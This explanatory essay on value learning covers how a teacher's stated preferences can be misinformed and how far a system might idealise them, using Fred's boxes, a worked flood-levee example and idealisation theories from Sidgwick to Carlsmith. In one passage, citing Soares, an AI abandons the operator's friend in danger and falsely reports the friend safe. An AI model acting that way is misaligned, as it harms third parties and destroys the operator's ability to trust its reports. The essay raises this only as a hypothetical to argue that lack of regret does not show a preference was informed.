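# How a teacher's stated preferences can be misinformed, and how a value-learning system can correct for it

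## What it means for a teacher's preference to be misinformed

In value learning, an AI system infers what to aim for from evidence about what people want, instead of pursuing a goal a programmer wrote beforehand. The system is called the value learner, and the person who supplies the evidence is the teacher. A teacher may give orders, demonstrate a task, press a button marked good or bad, or pick the better of two answers. Contributors to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, trace the idea to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that a machine should consider many possible sets of values and weight each by its probability, given what the machine has observed.

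The main reason to have a machine learn goals is that they are hard to write down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the example of a very capable machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Learning from a person might supply the missing restrictions, but the machine would also learn the person's mistakes. A teacher's stated preference (what the teacher says, chooses or rates higher, taken at face value) is misinformed if the teacher would give it up after someone corrected a mistake or filled a gap in their understanding. The informed preference is what the teacher would prefer once the relevant mistakes and gaps were fixed. The teacher's considered interests are whatever their informed preferences favour as a whole.

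Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. Developers show people two or more outputs for the same request and record which one they pick. They then train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the picked outputs, and adjust the chatbot until its own outputs score well. In Freedman, Svegliato and Russell's description, the teacher picks the output that they believe best accomplishes the objective. A teacher who believes a false answer will pick it, the choice will be recorded like any other, and the reward model will learn to score similar answers highly.

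In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) writes that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption, explicit or implicit, that a system aligned with human preferences will also be aligned with human values. Economists have long used a related idea, that people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. Li cites the philosopher Daniel Hausman for a known objection to this idea, that preferences can be misinformed.

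Preference inference, a broader term, means working back from behaviour to the goals and beliefs that would explain it. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Soares credits to Ng and Russell (2000), a system watches somebody act and tries to identify the reward function behind the actions. The reasoning is ordinary inference from evidence. *A social learning formalism* (Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2014) gives the example of a teacher with a plus button and a robot that has to find out whether a press means "that was good" or "that was better than before". The robot can repeat an action that earned a press. The teacher should press again if presses mean "good", but not if they mean "better than before". Suppose the robot starts with even odds, and the chance of no second press is 20% if presses mean "good" and 90% if they mean "better than before" (figures made up for illustration). If the teacher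 doesn't press again, the probability of "better than before" rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or 82%. The robot can't check the answer directly, because no sensor measures what a teacher wants.

### Fred and the two boxes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the problem in miniature. Exactly one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a friend to give him box A. The friend happens to know that the diamond is in box B. A friend who hands over box A and shrugs, since Fred got what he chose, has in Yudkowsky's view not helped Fred, and he offers four ways of stating what is wrong:

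1. Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A. Box B would have made him happier.
2. One can predict that Fred, having taken box A, will look back and wish for the other box, and that he would have no such regret about box B.
3. What Fred was after was the box with the diamond in it. "Box A" was only his guess about which one that was.
4. Had Fred known where the diamond was, he would have picked box B.

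All four are true of Fred, but the first two depend on his opening the box. Suppose instead that he locks box A in a safe and dies content. He feels no disappointment or regret, yet he still wanted the diamond and would still have picked box B had he known. Soares gives a more troubling version. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The operator's AI system can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may well like life better in the second case.

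Disappointment and regret can therefore indicate that a preference was misinformed, but their absence doesn't show that it was well informed. The definition of a misinformed preference follows Yudkowsky's last formulation, about what Fred would have picked had he known. As the remark about what Fred was after explains, his pick would change because he valued the diamond for itself and box A as a way of getting it.

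Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision and the want behind it his volition. Li describes an older pair of terms, revealed preferences (the ones people act on) and ideal preferences (the ones they would have if rational and informed). The distinction between stated and informed preferences is roughly the same as these two. The match is inexact because being rational requires more than being informed, and because Yudkowsky's volition also includes what Fred would want if he thought faster and were more the person he wished to be. That broader definition leads to what philosophers call full-information theories of the good.

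Someone who sees that a request is mistaken still has to decide how to respond. The friend in Yudkowsky's example could advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time. Three of these six options leave Fred as ignorant as before, including two that get him the diamond.

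### Four places for a mistake

A rough model of choice helps to locate the fault. The teacher has a set of options in mind, K. For each option a in K, the teacher considers the ways the facts might stand, s, and gives each a probability p(s). The teacher also predicts the result r(a, s) of taking the option if the facts stand that way, and puts a value v on the result. The expected value of the option is

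E(a) = Σ p(s) × v(r(a, s)), summed over every s,

and the teacher picks the option in K with the highest E. (Hardly anyone does this sum on paper. The model only needs to be close enough to show which part has failed.) Concepts have no letter of their own, because they sit underneath all the others. People think about facts, options and results in words, and a concept ties a word to the things it covers. If the tie is wrong, the sum can be in perfect order and still be about the wrong things.

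In Fred's case, K contains box A and box B. Suppose he is 70% sure the diamond is in box A, and he values a diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0. Box A is then worth 0.7 to him and box B 0.3. When he learns that the diamond is in box B, these figures become 0 and 1, and his preference flips. His values, v, which a value learner is trying to find, don't change.

Missing knowledge is a fault in p. The teacher doesn't know something relevant to the choice, or believes something false about it. Cederborg and Oudeyer give a fuller example than Fred. Steve expects a man called Bill to break into his building, and has bought an expensive security robot to film him and get revenge through the police. One night the robot sees a masked burglar who is clearly much taller than Bill. It hides, sounds the alarm and starts sending video to Steve, who orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, gives it a huge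 negative rating for hiding, and tells it to move forward. If the robot obeys, the burglar will see it and steal it, and Steve will lose the robot without getting any film of Bill. Taken at face value, the order and the rating both favour moving forward.

A teacher who misunderstands a concept, such as a term or category, misinterprets even true statements that use it. Someone who thinks a sell-by date is the day food becomes dangerous will tell a kitchen robot to throw out good milk. Reading them the label again will only reinforce that instruction, because they already have the date right.

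When the teacher has not imagined a strategy, the fault is in K, because the teacher has neither ranked nor forbidden it. Yudkowsky describes someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see, and prefer, a neat way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Soares points out that a superintelligent machine would be useful precisely for finding plans that its programmers never imagined, so such gaps are normal when working with a capable system. They are also hard to learn from, because the teacher has expressed no view on the missing option.

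An unforeseen consequence is a result that the teacher failed to work out or picture when considering an option, so it is a fault in r. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's example, a teacher comes home delighted with a spotless apartment, but would have objected to how the robot cleaned it if they had learned how much the noise disturbed the neighbours.

This division comes roughly from Cederborg and Oudeyer. Their list of ways a teacher can fall short covers gaps in factual knowledge, concepts the teacher hasn't grasped, strategies that never came to mind, and consequences the teacher doesn't know about. They also mention wanting things because of a misunderstanding, and they end the list with "etc." They offer the list in passing, with no experiment to support it, so it deserves no more weight than any other convenient way to sort these cases.

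Every teacher is ignorant of many things, so a preference should count as misinformed only when the missing knowledge is relevant. Cederborg and Oudeyer treat a piece of knowledge as relevant if the teacher, once aware of it, would consider it relevant to what the learner should do. For example, a teacher might praise a robot for cleaning an apartment without knowing that it swept dust under the rug. If the teacher wants the apartment clean, the hidden dust is relevant and the praise is misinformed. If the teacher only wants the apartment to look clean before guests arrive, the dust may not be relevant, in which case the praise is not misinformed.

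Under their definition, the learner should also do what the informed version of the teacher would think best for the actual, uninformed teacher. Suppose that Steve will never find out that the burglar was somebody else unless the robot moves, and that finding out matters more to him than the robot does. An informed Steve already knows it was somebody else, so he would only want to save the robot if he were choosing for himself, but he would tell it to move for the real Steve's sake.

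### An invented flood plan

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a town official instructs a planning system that has to produce a flood plan for the next 30 years. The chance of a flood in any one year is 1%. A flood does $40m of damage, and a levee that would stop it costs $6m.

The chance that a single year passes without a flood is 0.99. If the years are independent, the chance that 30 in a row do so is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, which leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood during the plan. Counting the first flood only, the expected loss without a levee is 0.26 × $40m = $10.4m. The levee is therefore worth $10.4m − $6m = $4.4m net. (Counting every flood would raise the expected loss to $12m. Neither figure allows for interest.)

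A false belief makes the official's preference misinformed only if correcting the belief would change the preference. With a 1% chance of a flood each year, the $6m levee is worth building if a flood would do more than about $23m of damage. An official in the invented town who puts the damage at $30m is badly mistaken but still wants the levee, so the preference is not misinformed. An official who puts the damage at $15m expects to lose $3.9m without a levee, so refuses to spend $6m on one, and would change the instruction on hearing the right figure.

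The same town can illustrate the other kinds of failure. An official may hear engineers call this a hundred-year flood, remember that the last one came 20 years ago, and wrongly conclude that the next is 80 years off. Another may have compared the levee with doing nothing but never considered letting the river flood the meadows upstream. A third may order the levee without thinking about where the water will go instead, which might be the next village.

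A preference can also rest on two mistakes, so that correcting only one doesn't change it. Suppose the invented official believes that the yearly chance of a flood is 0.5% and that a flood would do $20m of damage. Over 30 years, that makes a 14% chance of a flood and an expected loss of $2.8m, so the official refuses a $6m levee. Correcting only the chance raises the expected loss to $5.2m, and correcting only the damage raises it to $5.6m. Both are still below the cost of the levee, but correcting both mistakes raises the expected loss to $10.4m. A system that tried only one correction might conclude that the official simply did not want a levee.

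The invented town shows again that regret can be a poor guide. There is a 74% chance that no flood comes in 30 years. If none comes, an official who built the levee has spent $6m for nothing and may regret it, while one who refused it because of a false damage figure looks prudent. But nobody could have told either of them beforehand that no flood would come, so correcting an official's understanding means supplying the odds and the costs, not hindsight.

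### The repair tells them apart

Any of these failures can easily be described as one of the others. The teacher who missed the banana plan didn't know the fact that three ropes and a teddy bear would work, and the meaning of a sell-by date is also a fact. Cederborg and Oudeyer don't separate the categories cleanly either. In their explanation of "informed", the specific facts a teacher may lack include both the contents of a box and long-term consequences, and understanding concepts includes knowing what types of action are possible.

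These categories are loose in theory, but the distinctions become clearer when someone has to correct the mistake. One can tell a teacher a missing fact in a sentence. A misunderstood concept needs reteaching, because the teacher will interpret every new sentence through the same misunderstanding. Someone has to suggest a missing option, since a teacher can know all about ropes and bananas and never think of the plan. For a missed consequence, someone has to work it out or show it to the teacher. An official in the invented town can know that the chance is 1% a year and that the plan runs for 30 years, and still treat the risk as negligible because they haven't combined the two. Repeating "1% a year" won't help that official, who needs to see that the chance over 30 years is about 26%.

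In practice, a system can identify the kind of failure by checking whether new facts, a new option, or an explanation of a concept changes the teacher's preference. The test is imperfect because a new option has consequences of its own, which the teacher may fail to foresee, and a good explanation of a concept usually includes a few new facts. But it keeps the system from responding to every mistake with more facts.

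### What misinformation is not

Behaviour can be a poor guide to what someone wants even when that person is not misinformed. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) describes a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. The teacher understands quite well that this damages their teeth, and dislikes the damage, but eats the candy anyway out of weakness of will. More information would not help, and a learner that took the behaviour at face value might look for more efficient ways to damage the teacher's teeth.

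Some behaviour does not express the preference it seems to. A basketball player who misses the hoop did not want to miss, as Cederborg notes, and a robot that can score should not copy the miss. People who write their passwords on notes beside the computer do so because they cannot remember them all, not because they want to share them. Given that limit, the notes may even be sensible. Ratings have the same problem. Cederborg and Oudeyer cite studies in which people pressed the reward button to encourage a robot that they knew was doing badly.

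Inconsistency is a separate problem. Yudkowsky calls it "muddle", and his example is a person who would not want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Learning more about bananas would not resolve this. Inconsistency is also common. Li reports a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. What people say they prefer also often differs from what they do, so even a stated preference may be inconsistent, whether or not it is informed.

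Fred's case can fall on the border between muddle and misinformation. Yudkowsky imagines him refusing to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, though he would certainly be indignant to find box A empty. Fred is misinformed in that he lacks a fact, but he won't accept that fact from anyone, and Yudkowsky classes his volition on the point as muddled.

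The remaining case is a plain difference of taste, where v is unusual but every other part of the model is sound. An official in the invented town might know the odds, the damage and the cost, have looked at the alternatives and have thought about the village downstream, yet still refuse the levee because it would wall the town off from its river. This official considers the open bank worth more than the $4.4m. Others may object on behalf of the people who would be flooded, but the preference contains no error to correct. However, a system that sees only the refusal will have a hard time telling this official from the one who had the damage figure wrong.

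## Choosing how much to idealise the teacher

An informed preference is what a hypothetical version of the teacher, without certain mistakes and gaps in knowledge, would want. Philosophers call this imagined improvement an idealisation. Before a value learner can estimate an informed preference, its designers have to decide how much to idealise the teacher. In the invented town, a small idealisation gives the present official the correct damage figure. A very large one produces an official who knows everything about rivers, budgets and her own motives, has reflected for centuries and has outgrown her prejudices. These two versions of the official might want different flood plans.

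A minimal idealisation corrects the teacher's concepts, probabilities, predicted results and list of options, but does not change their values. A full idealisation also lets the values change.

### Five versions of the improved teacher

In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick addresses a problem with defining a man's good by his desires. Some conduct damages a man's desires, so he may live like a contented pig until he dies and never want anything better. Sidgwick therefore asks what the man would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them.

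Later definitions add conditions on how the person thinks. The economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted desires as rational if they survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. The philosopher Peter Railton asked what a person would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors in thinking.

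*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), a LessWrong essay, compares definitions of this type with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent machine should pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. In a later version, described in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the imagined people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does and understand themselves perfectly.

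None of these writers had the four kinds of failure in mind, but their definitions would repair different ones.

| Idealisation | Failures it would repair | What else it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick: foresight and imagination | Unforeseen consequences, and unimagined strategies, since he includes every open course | Desires that depended on not picturing the results |
| Harsanyi: facts, care and a good state of mind | Missing knowledge, and consequences that careful reasoning can reach | Preferences that came from anger or panic |
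| Brandt: repeated, vivid exposure to facts | Missing knowledge, and consequences that the person knew of but had not pictured | Any desire that fades under the treatment |
| Railton: an informed adviser | Missing knowledge and unforeseen consequences | Wants that the adviser would not want the person to have |
| Yudkowsky: more knowledge, faster thought, personal growth | Missing knowledge, unimagined strategies and unforeseen consequences | The person's values |

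None of the definitions explicitly mentions misunderstood concepts. An official who thinks that hundred-year floods come exactly a century apart could have every record of the river and misread them all. Full information helps only if being "informed" includes understanding. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, includes understanding when stating the theory that a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully comprehended her situation and the ways her life might go.

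### Why the informed self has to be an adviser

A fully informed person makes a poor stand-in for an uninformed one. Suppose someone wants to go to the cinema. She would benefit from looking up the session times, but *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that her informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. In the invented town, an official who knew everything would know which night the river will rise, and would have no use for the gauge and siren that the actual official needs.

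Railton's wording solves this problem because the informed self considers what he would want his actual, ignorant self to want, rather than choosing for himself. Rosati calls such theories ideal-adviser theories. Cederborg and Oudeyer's definition includes the same step, so an informed Steve would send the robot forward for the real Steve's sake.

The step assumes that the adviser cares about the person she advises. One commenter on the LessWrong essay doubts that knowing more guarantees this. An adviser who has changed enough might decide that the original person isn't really her, and recommend whatever would make that person's life most amusing to watch. A small idealisation mostly avoids the problem, because an official who has only learned the right damage figure still cares about the same town and the same career.

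### Whether one person can compare every life

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) begins with choices between a secular and a religious life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person picks, she will come to value some of what it contains, so the choice also changes how she would judge the options. To rank them, an informed version of her has to compare the loves and hates of all the people she could become.

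Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, accepts that actual preferences can be misinformed, but argues that full information is an unworkable remedy. He assumes that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can impair her judgement of another. The most plausible arrangement is then for her idealised self to live each life in turn, forget it afterwards, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that someone who remembers all those lives at once sees them differently from anyone who lived just one, and so may still misjudge them. The process might also drive her mad. Requiring the idealised self to be sane may not help, since anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for her might go mad too.

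Sobel has two further objections that do not depend on amnesia. A person's outlook changes over the years, so she has a different informed self for each moment, and these selves may disagree. An informed self used to near-perfection might also see the actual person's life as people see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answers the first three of these with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system simulates many versions of the person, from different starting times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. No single mind has to hold every life, and voting settles disagreements between versions from different moments. The essay raises three remaining concerns. No member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the value of the lives she missed.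 If most possible lives would drive the person mad, a random draw of members could produce a mad majority. And if the simulations have to be fairly accurate, they might create moral agents, and whoever runs the system would have responsibilities to them.

The essay also argues that a value learner can work with a method that usually gets close to what a person wants. The standard is stricter for the definitions of a person's good that Sobel and Rosati attack, because a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case.

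In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky answers the "better off dead" objection separately. In laboratory studies, people typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who compares the actual person's life with her own would therefore see an enormous loss and exaggerate it. Yudkowsky argues that any usable idealisation has to remove this effect anyway, because experimenters can exploit it to make people's preferences circular. He also doubts Sobel's assumption that the person who has lived a life is the right judge of it. A version of him who had become a heroin addict would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't think that is a reason to give him any.

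These objections are much stronger for large choices than for small ones. Choosing between a levee and a flooded meadow doesn't turn anyone into a different person, so the invented official's informed self can compare them without living through several lives. Moving the whole town to a hill could change what people value. After 20 years, those who moved and those who stayed would judge by different tastes, formed on the hill or beside the river, so full information about both futures would not by itself provide a neutral standard for comparing them.

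### Whether the informed self has any authority

A person might not care about even a perfectly clear verdict from her informed self. Loeb's (1995) *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions: that a person's good must depend on something in her, or she would have no reason to take an interest in it, and that people who know more are better placed to judge. A small correction satisfies both, but as the idealisation grows, the judge knows more and has less in common with the actual person.

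Rosati argues that the judgments of our fully informed selves lack authority over us. Beaulieu's thesis on this argument, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, explains one of Rosati's reasons. The theory that these judgments have authority identifies a person with her current motives, but she may have ideals about who to become that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that such ideals are themselves among a person's motives, so an informed self would inherit them. That seems right for an official who is short-tempered and wishes she weren't. The reply helps less when more information would also change the ideals.

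David Velleman raised a different problem for Brandt. A person can learn the same fact through words, pictures or numbers, and these may move her differently, so "vividly informed" doesn't describe a single state of mind. An official in the invented town could hear that there is a 26% chance of a flood, or a 74% chance of none, or could look at a map of the streets that would flood. If she wants the levee after one of these accurate descriptions and not after another, the facts alone don't determine which preference is the informed one.

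Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, takes the problem of divergence furthest. He criticises the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something that present-day Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe explains that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or the process that produced him may simply have turned a human being into an alien.

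Human beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together, so an idealiser can't simply hold the values fixed and change the rest. Carlsmith contrasts people with a robot that has "maximise paperclips" written in a slot for its goal. The robot's makers can increase its knowledge and intelligence while leaving the slot unchanged. If people also stored their values in a separate place, one could check whether an idealisation had left them intact.

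Smaller cases raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith supposes that a certain novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A fully informed altruist would presumably have read it. Whether the book shows her something or brainwashes her, she will afterwards believe that it showed her something. One possible test is to discount any influence that would have worked whatever its content. But this would discount people's attachment to whichever town they happened to grow up in, which few regard as brainwashing, and it would miss harmful messages that work because of their content.

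Carlsmith considers choosing the idealisation procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealised ones, and thinks all three options have problems. The last is circular because we would need her idealised attitudes to choose the procedure that identifies them. He concludes that people can't leave the choice of their values to a hypothetical self unless they decide to give that self authority.

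### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky anticipated some of this trouble with three measures, which he calls ad hoc. One of them, distance, is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree after an explanation, like an official who asks for the levee once she hears the right damage figure. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At a long distance, she would find the wish incomprehensible, as with Galaxy Joe's mirrors.

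Yudkowsky gives an example of medium distance. Fred has decided to kill a man, and says his reason is that the man hurts other people. Inspection of Fred's mind shows that he hates the man, that his stated reason is a rationalisation, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, although Fred would not readily agree today.

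Spread is how unpredictable the result is. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. Suppose a system models the official's reflections on the levee 100 times, changing only the order in which she meets the arguments. If 97 of the imagined officials want the levee, the result is informative about her values. If 55 want it and 45 don't, her values don't yet determine an answer. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain with or without the banana. It is separate from spread because a perfectly predictable preference can still contradict itself.

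Yudkowsky uses these measures to limit what an idealisation may justify. All three should weaken a recommendation to do something much faster than they weaken a warning against it. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that a person's distant future self would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. If spread and muddle are too great, an early system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or suspend itself.

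His rule is stricter for people who help other people. They should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too ready to run other people's lives for their own good. He thinks a very powerful machine needs different precautions, because without them it might warn someone that a wish would be fatal and then grant it anyway. The rule for people is still a reasonable first limit on how far a system should idealise its teacher, though cases where the system should override the teacher need separate treatment.

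### Correcting particular mistakes

A designer who accepts these criticisms can give up on the perfect adviser and correct only the mistakes that affect the choice at hand. In a clear example from Carlsmith, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens. Once Alfred knows this, he will stop caring about its happiness. His mistake is instrumental, because he wants to make a conscious animal happy and taking a robot to the park doesn't do that.

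In his comment on the LessWrong essay, Yudkowsky outlines how a machine could make such a correction. The system first builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. It then separates the model's values from its beliefs, replaces the person's beliefs with its own better ones, and runs the model again. If someone reaches for a glass of bleach thinking it is water, the original model predicts that he will drink it, while the altered model, with the same values, predicts that he will ask for water. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of a human would be very messy and that extracting consistent values from it would be hard.

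Local correction can also make a decision worse, because mistakes can cancel out. Suppose the invented official believes that the yearly chance of a flood is 0.5%, half the true figure, and that a flood would do $80m of damage, twice the true figure. Over 30 years she expects to lose 14% of $80m, or $11.2m, so she orders the $6m levee. She would also order it if she had both figures right. A system that corrects only the damage figure reduces her expected loss to $5.6m, so she cancels the order. The correction is true and relevant, but it moves her away from her informed preference.

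The system can remedy this by correcting all the relevant mistakes it can identify, then comparing the preferences. Testing every combination of corrections soon becomes impractical, since ten suspected mistakes give 1,024 combinations. One comparison with all ten corrected shows whether the corrections together change the preferences, and if they do, the system can look for the ones responsible.

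A more serious limit is that few human errors are as tidy as Alfred's. Carlsmith lists seven other kinds of case that people hope an idealisation will resolve:

- Betty is passionate about a cause, but only because she wants to impress a friend.
- Cindy holds an ethical theory that she would drop if she saw its implications.
- Denny would donate money instead of buying a piano if he vividly imagined the lives it would save.
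- Ernesto has to cut off his own hand to escape from under a boulder, and can't bring himself to do it.
- Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York.
- Giovanni has three moral intuitions that can't all be true.
- Harriet takes pleasure in a colleague's suffering and wishes that she didn't.

In these cases the idealiser has to decide which of the person's attitudes should take priority. Denny's problem resembles a failure to foresee a consequence, since he knows about the lives but hasn't pictured them. But picturing them may also change how much he cares. Updating Harriet's beliefs about the world won't settle which of her two wishes is the real one.

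### Narrow learning and other targets

How much to idealise the teacher also depends on how much the system is supposed to learn. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, from human behaviour. The function is meant to capture what humans care about, so that a machine maximising it can do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including data from people in simulated worlds with false memories, and still thinks this is difficult and probably the wrong aim. To do better than people, the system needs a good model of their mistakes.

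A commenter proposes that the system first find out how a person wants to live while she works out her values, and then learn those values only from lives of that kind. Shah answers that this still contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go, although they could be wrong about that too.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, contrasts the ambitious aim with narrow value learning. A narrow learner tries to learn what people are doing and their intermediate goals, such as keeping control of their machines, acquiring resources or understanding a problem better. Where their preferences are inconsistent, it aims only to do at least as well as they would and to make improvements they would reliably recognise, so it stays at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance from their current preferences.

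A narrow learner's weakness is that the intermediate goals it learns can become obsolete. It might notice that the invented official always keeps 10,000 sandbags in store and go on buying them after the levee has made them useless. To know when to stop, it has to know what the sandbags were for. Very capable systems may also produce plans that go far beyond correcting easily recognised errors, and then the teacher's ready agreement is no longer enough of a check.

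A system could aim at something other than the teacher's informed preferences. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or well-being, and values. Following informed preferences instead of instructions corrects for the teacher being misinformed. Aiming at well-being or values goes beyond that correction, because a fully informed person may knowingly sacrifice her own well-being or want something wrong.

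Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare and denies that satisfying them is what makes a person better off. The evidence is good when people are choosing for their own benefit and judge well what benefits them. On this view, the value learner needs to estimate how reliable a teacher is about a particular subject, and doesn't need to discover a perfectly idealised teacher. For example, the invented official's instructions may be excellent evidence of what residents think of a river view but poor evidence of the chance of a flood.

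*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the basic target of alignment. The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single score can't capture values a person hasn't made comparable. Preferences also change with time and context, so it is unclear which ones a general-purpose assistant should match. And expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should help negotiate them.

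In the invented flood planner example, good engineers would tell the official that the damage figure is wrong, propose the upstream meadow, and point out that the levee may flood the next village. They would do this because it is their job, without first calculating what a perfect version of the official would want. Their professional norms also give the village's interests a weight of their own, which those interests would lack if the system's only aim were to satisfy the official. Informed preferences still matter, because a good adviser has to work out whether the official refused the levee by mistake or on purpose.

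### How far debunking could go

Some information is about the teacher's values themselves. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider arguments that start from the claim that natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth. They compare this to taking a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns they took the pill loses their grounds for the belief, even though they haven't learned that it is false.

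Local debunking arguments apply this reasoning to particular values, and philosophers have used them against egoism, the desire for retribution, and the preference for one's own species. Global debunking arguments apply it to all moral values. In the most ambitious version that Dale and Saad discuss, human values are so deeply and irreparably mistaken that nobody could make a reasonable guess at the right ones, which would leave an AI system with no target. Dale and Saad call the standing of debunking arguments extremely controversial. They regard the global ones as arguably the least plausible, since a person may do better to reject an argument than to rebuild most of her beliefs around it.

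Value learners face a difficulty because the origin of a value is also a fact. Suppose the invented official cares far more about her own town than about the village downstream. She reads that evolution favoured loyalty to one's own group, and her preference for the town weakens. By the usual definition that preference was misinformed, because she gave it up after learning something true. Betty's case works the same way. A designer who means to correct only facts could therefore revise values without noticing. The clearest way to keep an idealisation minimal is to correct only for facts about the options and their results, and let the teacher decide whether to consider facts about the origins of her values.

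### Minimal or full

The best argument for full idealisation is that minimal idealisation leaves bad values in place. A minimally idealising system would give a cruel teacher accurate information about how to be cruel, and would accept Fred's hatred as readily as his wish for a diamond. Minimal idealisation also helps little with questions so new that the teacher has no settled view to correct. Dale and Saad note that the right target may depend on how much the system can affect. Aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences may be harmless if the assistant can affect only the user, but a system that can shape the whole future should not depend on one person's whims.

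However, most of the objections from Sobel, Rosati and Carlsmith grow stronger as the idealisation gets larger, and errors become harder to notice. If a system predicts that the official would want the levee once she knew the true damage, someone can show her the figures and ask, but nobody can check a prediction that she would want it after 1,000 years of reflection. Arbital recommends full extrapolation only to people who are confident they can align a system perfectly, which nobody has shown they can do.

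For a system that advises an identifiable teacher on a limited task, minimal idealisation is the better default. It should correct all the relevant mistakes together, include the adviser step, and stop where the teacher would no longer readily agree. This doesn't make the teacher's values right, and it protects the village downstream only as far as the official cares about it. Any further protection has to come from laws and the norms of the system's role, because imagining a kinder official than the real one is a poor substitute for them.

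## Telling a mistaken belief from an unusual taste

A system can correct a teacher's mistakes only if it can find them, and choices alone don't show whether the teacher has made one. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. Both explanations fit his choice equally well.

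The invented town has the same problem when its official refuses the $6m levee. Let q be the chance she gives to a flood within 30 years, and let w be what an open river is worth to her, in millions of dollars. If a flood does $40m of damage, she refuses whenever

40q < 6 + w.

An official who puts q at 5% and cares nothing for the view refuses the levee, because 2 is less than 6. An official who correctly puts q at 26% but values the view at $5m also refuses, because 10.4 is less than 11. Offering the levee at other prices doesn't separate a mistaken belief from a taste for the view. If an official would accept it for $1m but not for $2m, then 40q − w lies between 1 and 2. That fits a q of 4% and no interest in the view (1.6), but it also fits a q of 26% and a view worth $9m to her (1.4).

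A choice about flood insurance could separate these two cases. Insurance doesn't block anyone's view, so the most she would pay to insure the full $40m depends only on q. It would be $1.6m in the first case and $10.4m in the second. But this test works only if she weighs money and risk the way the system assumes.

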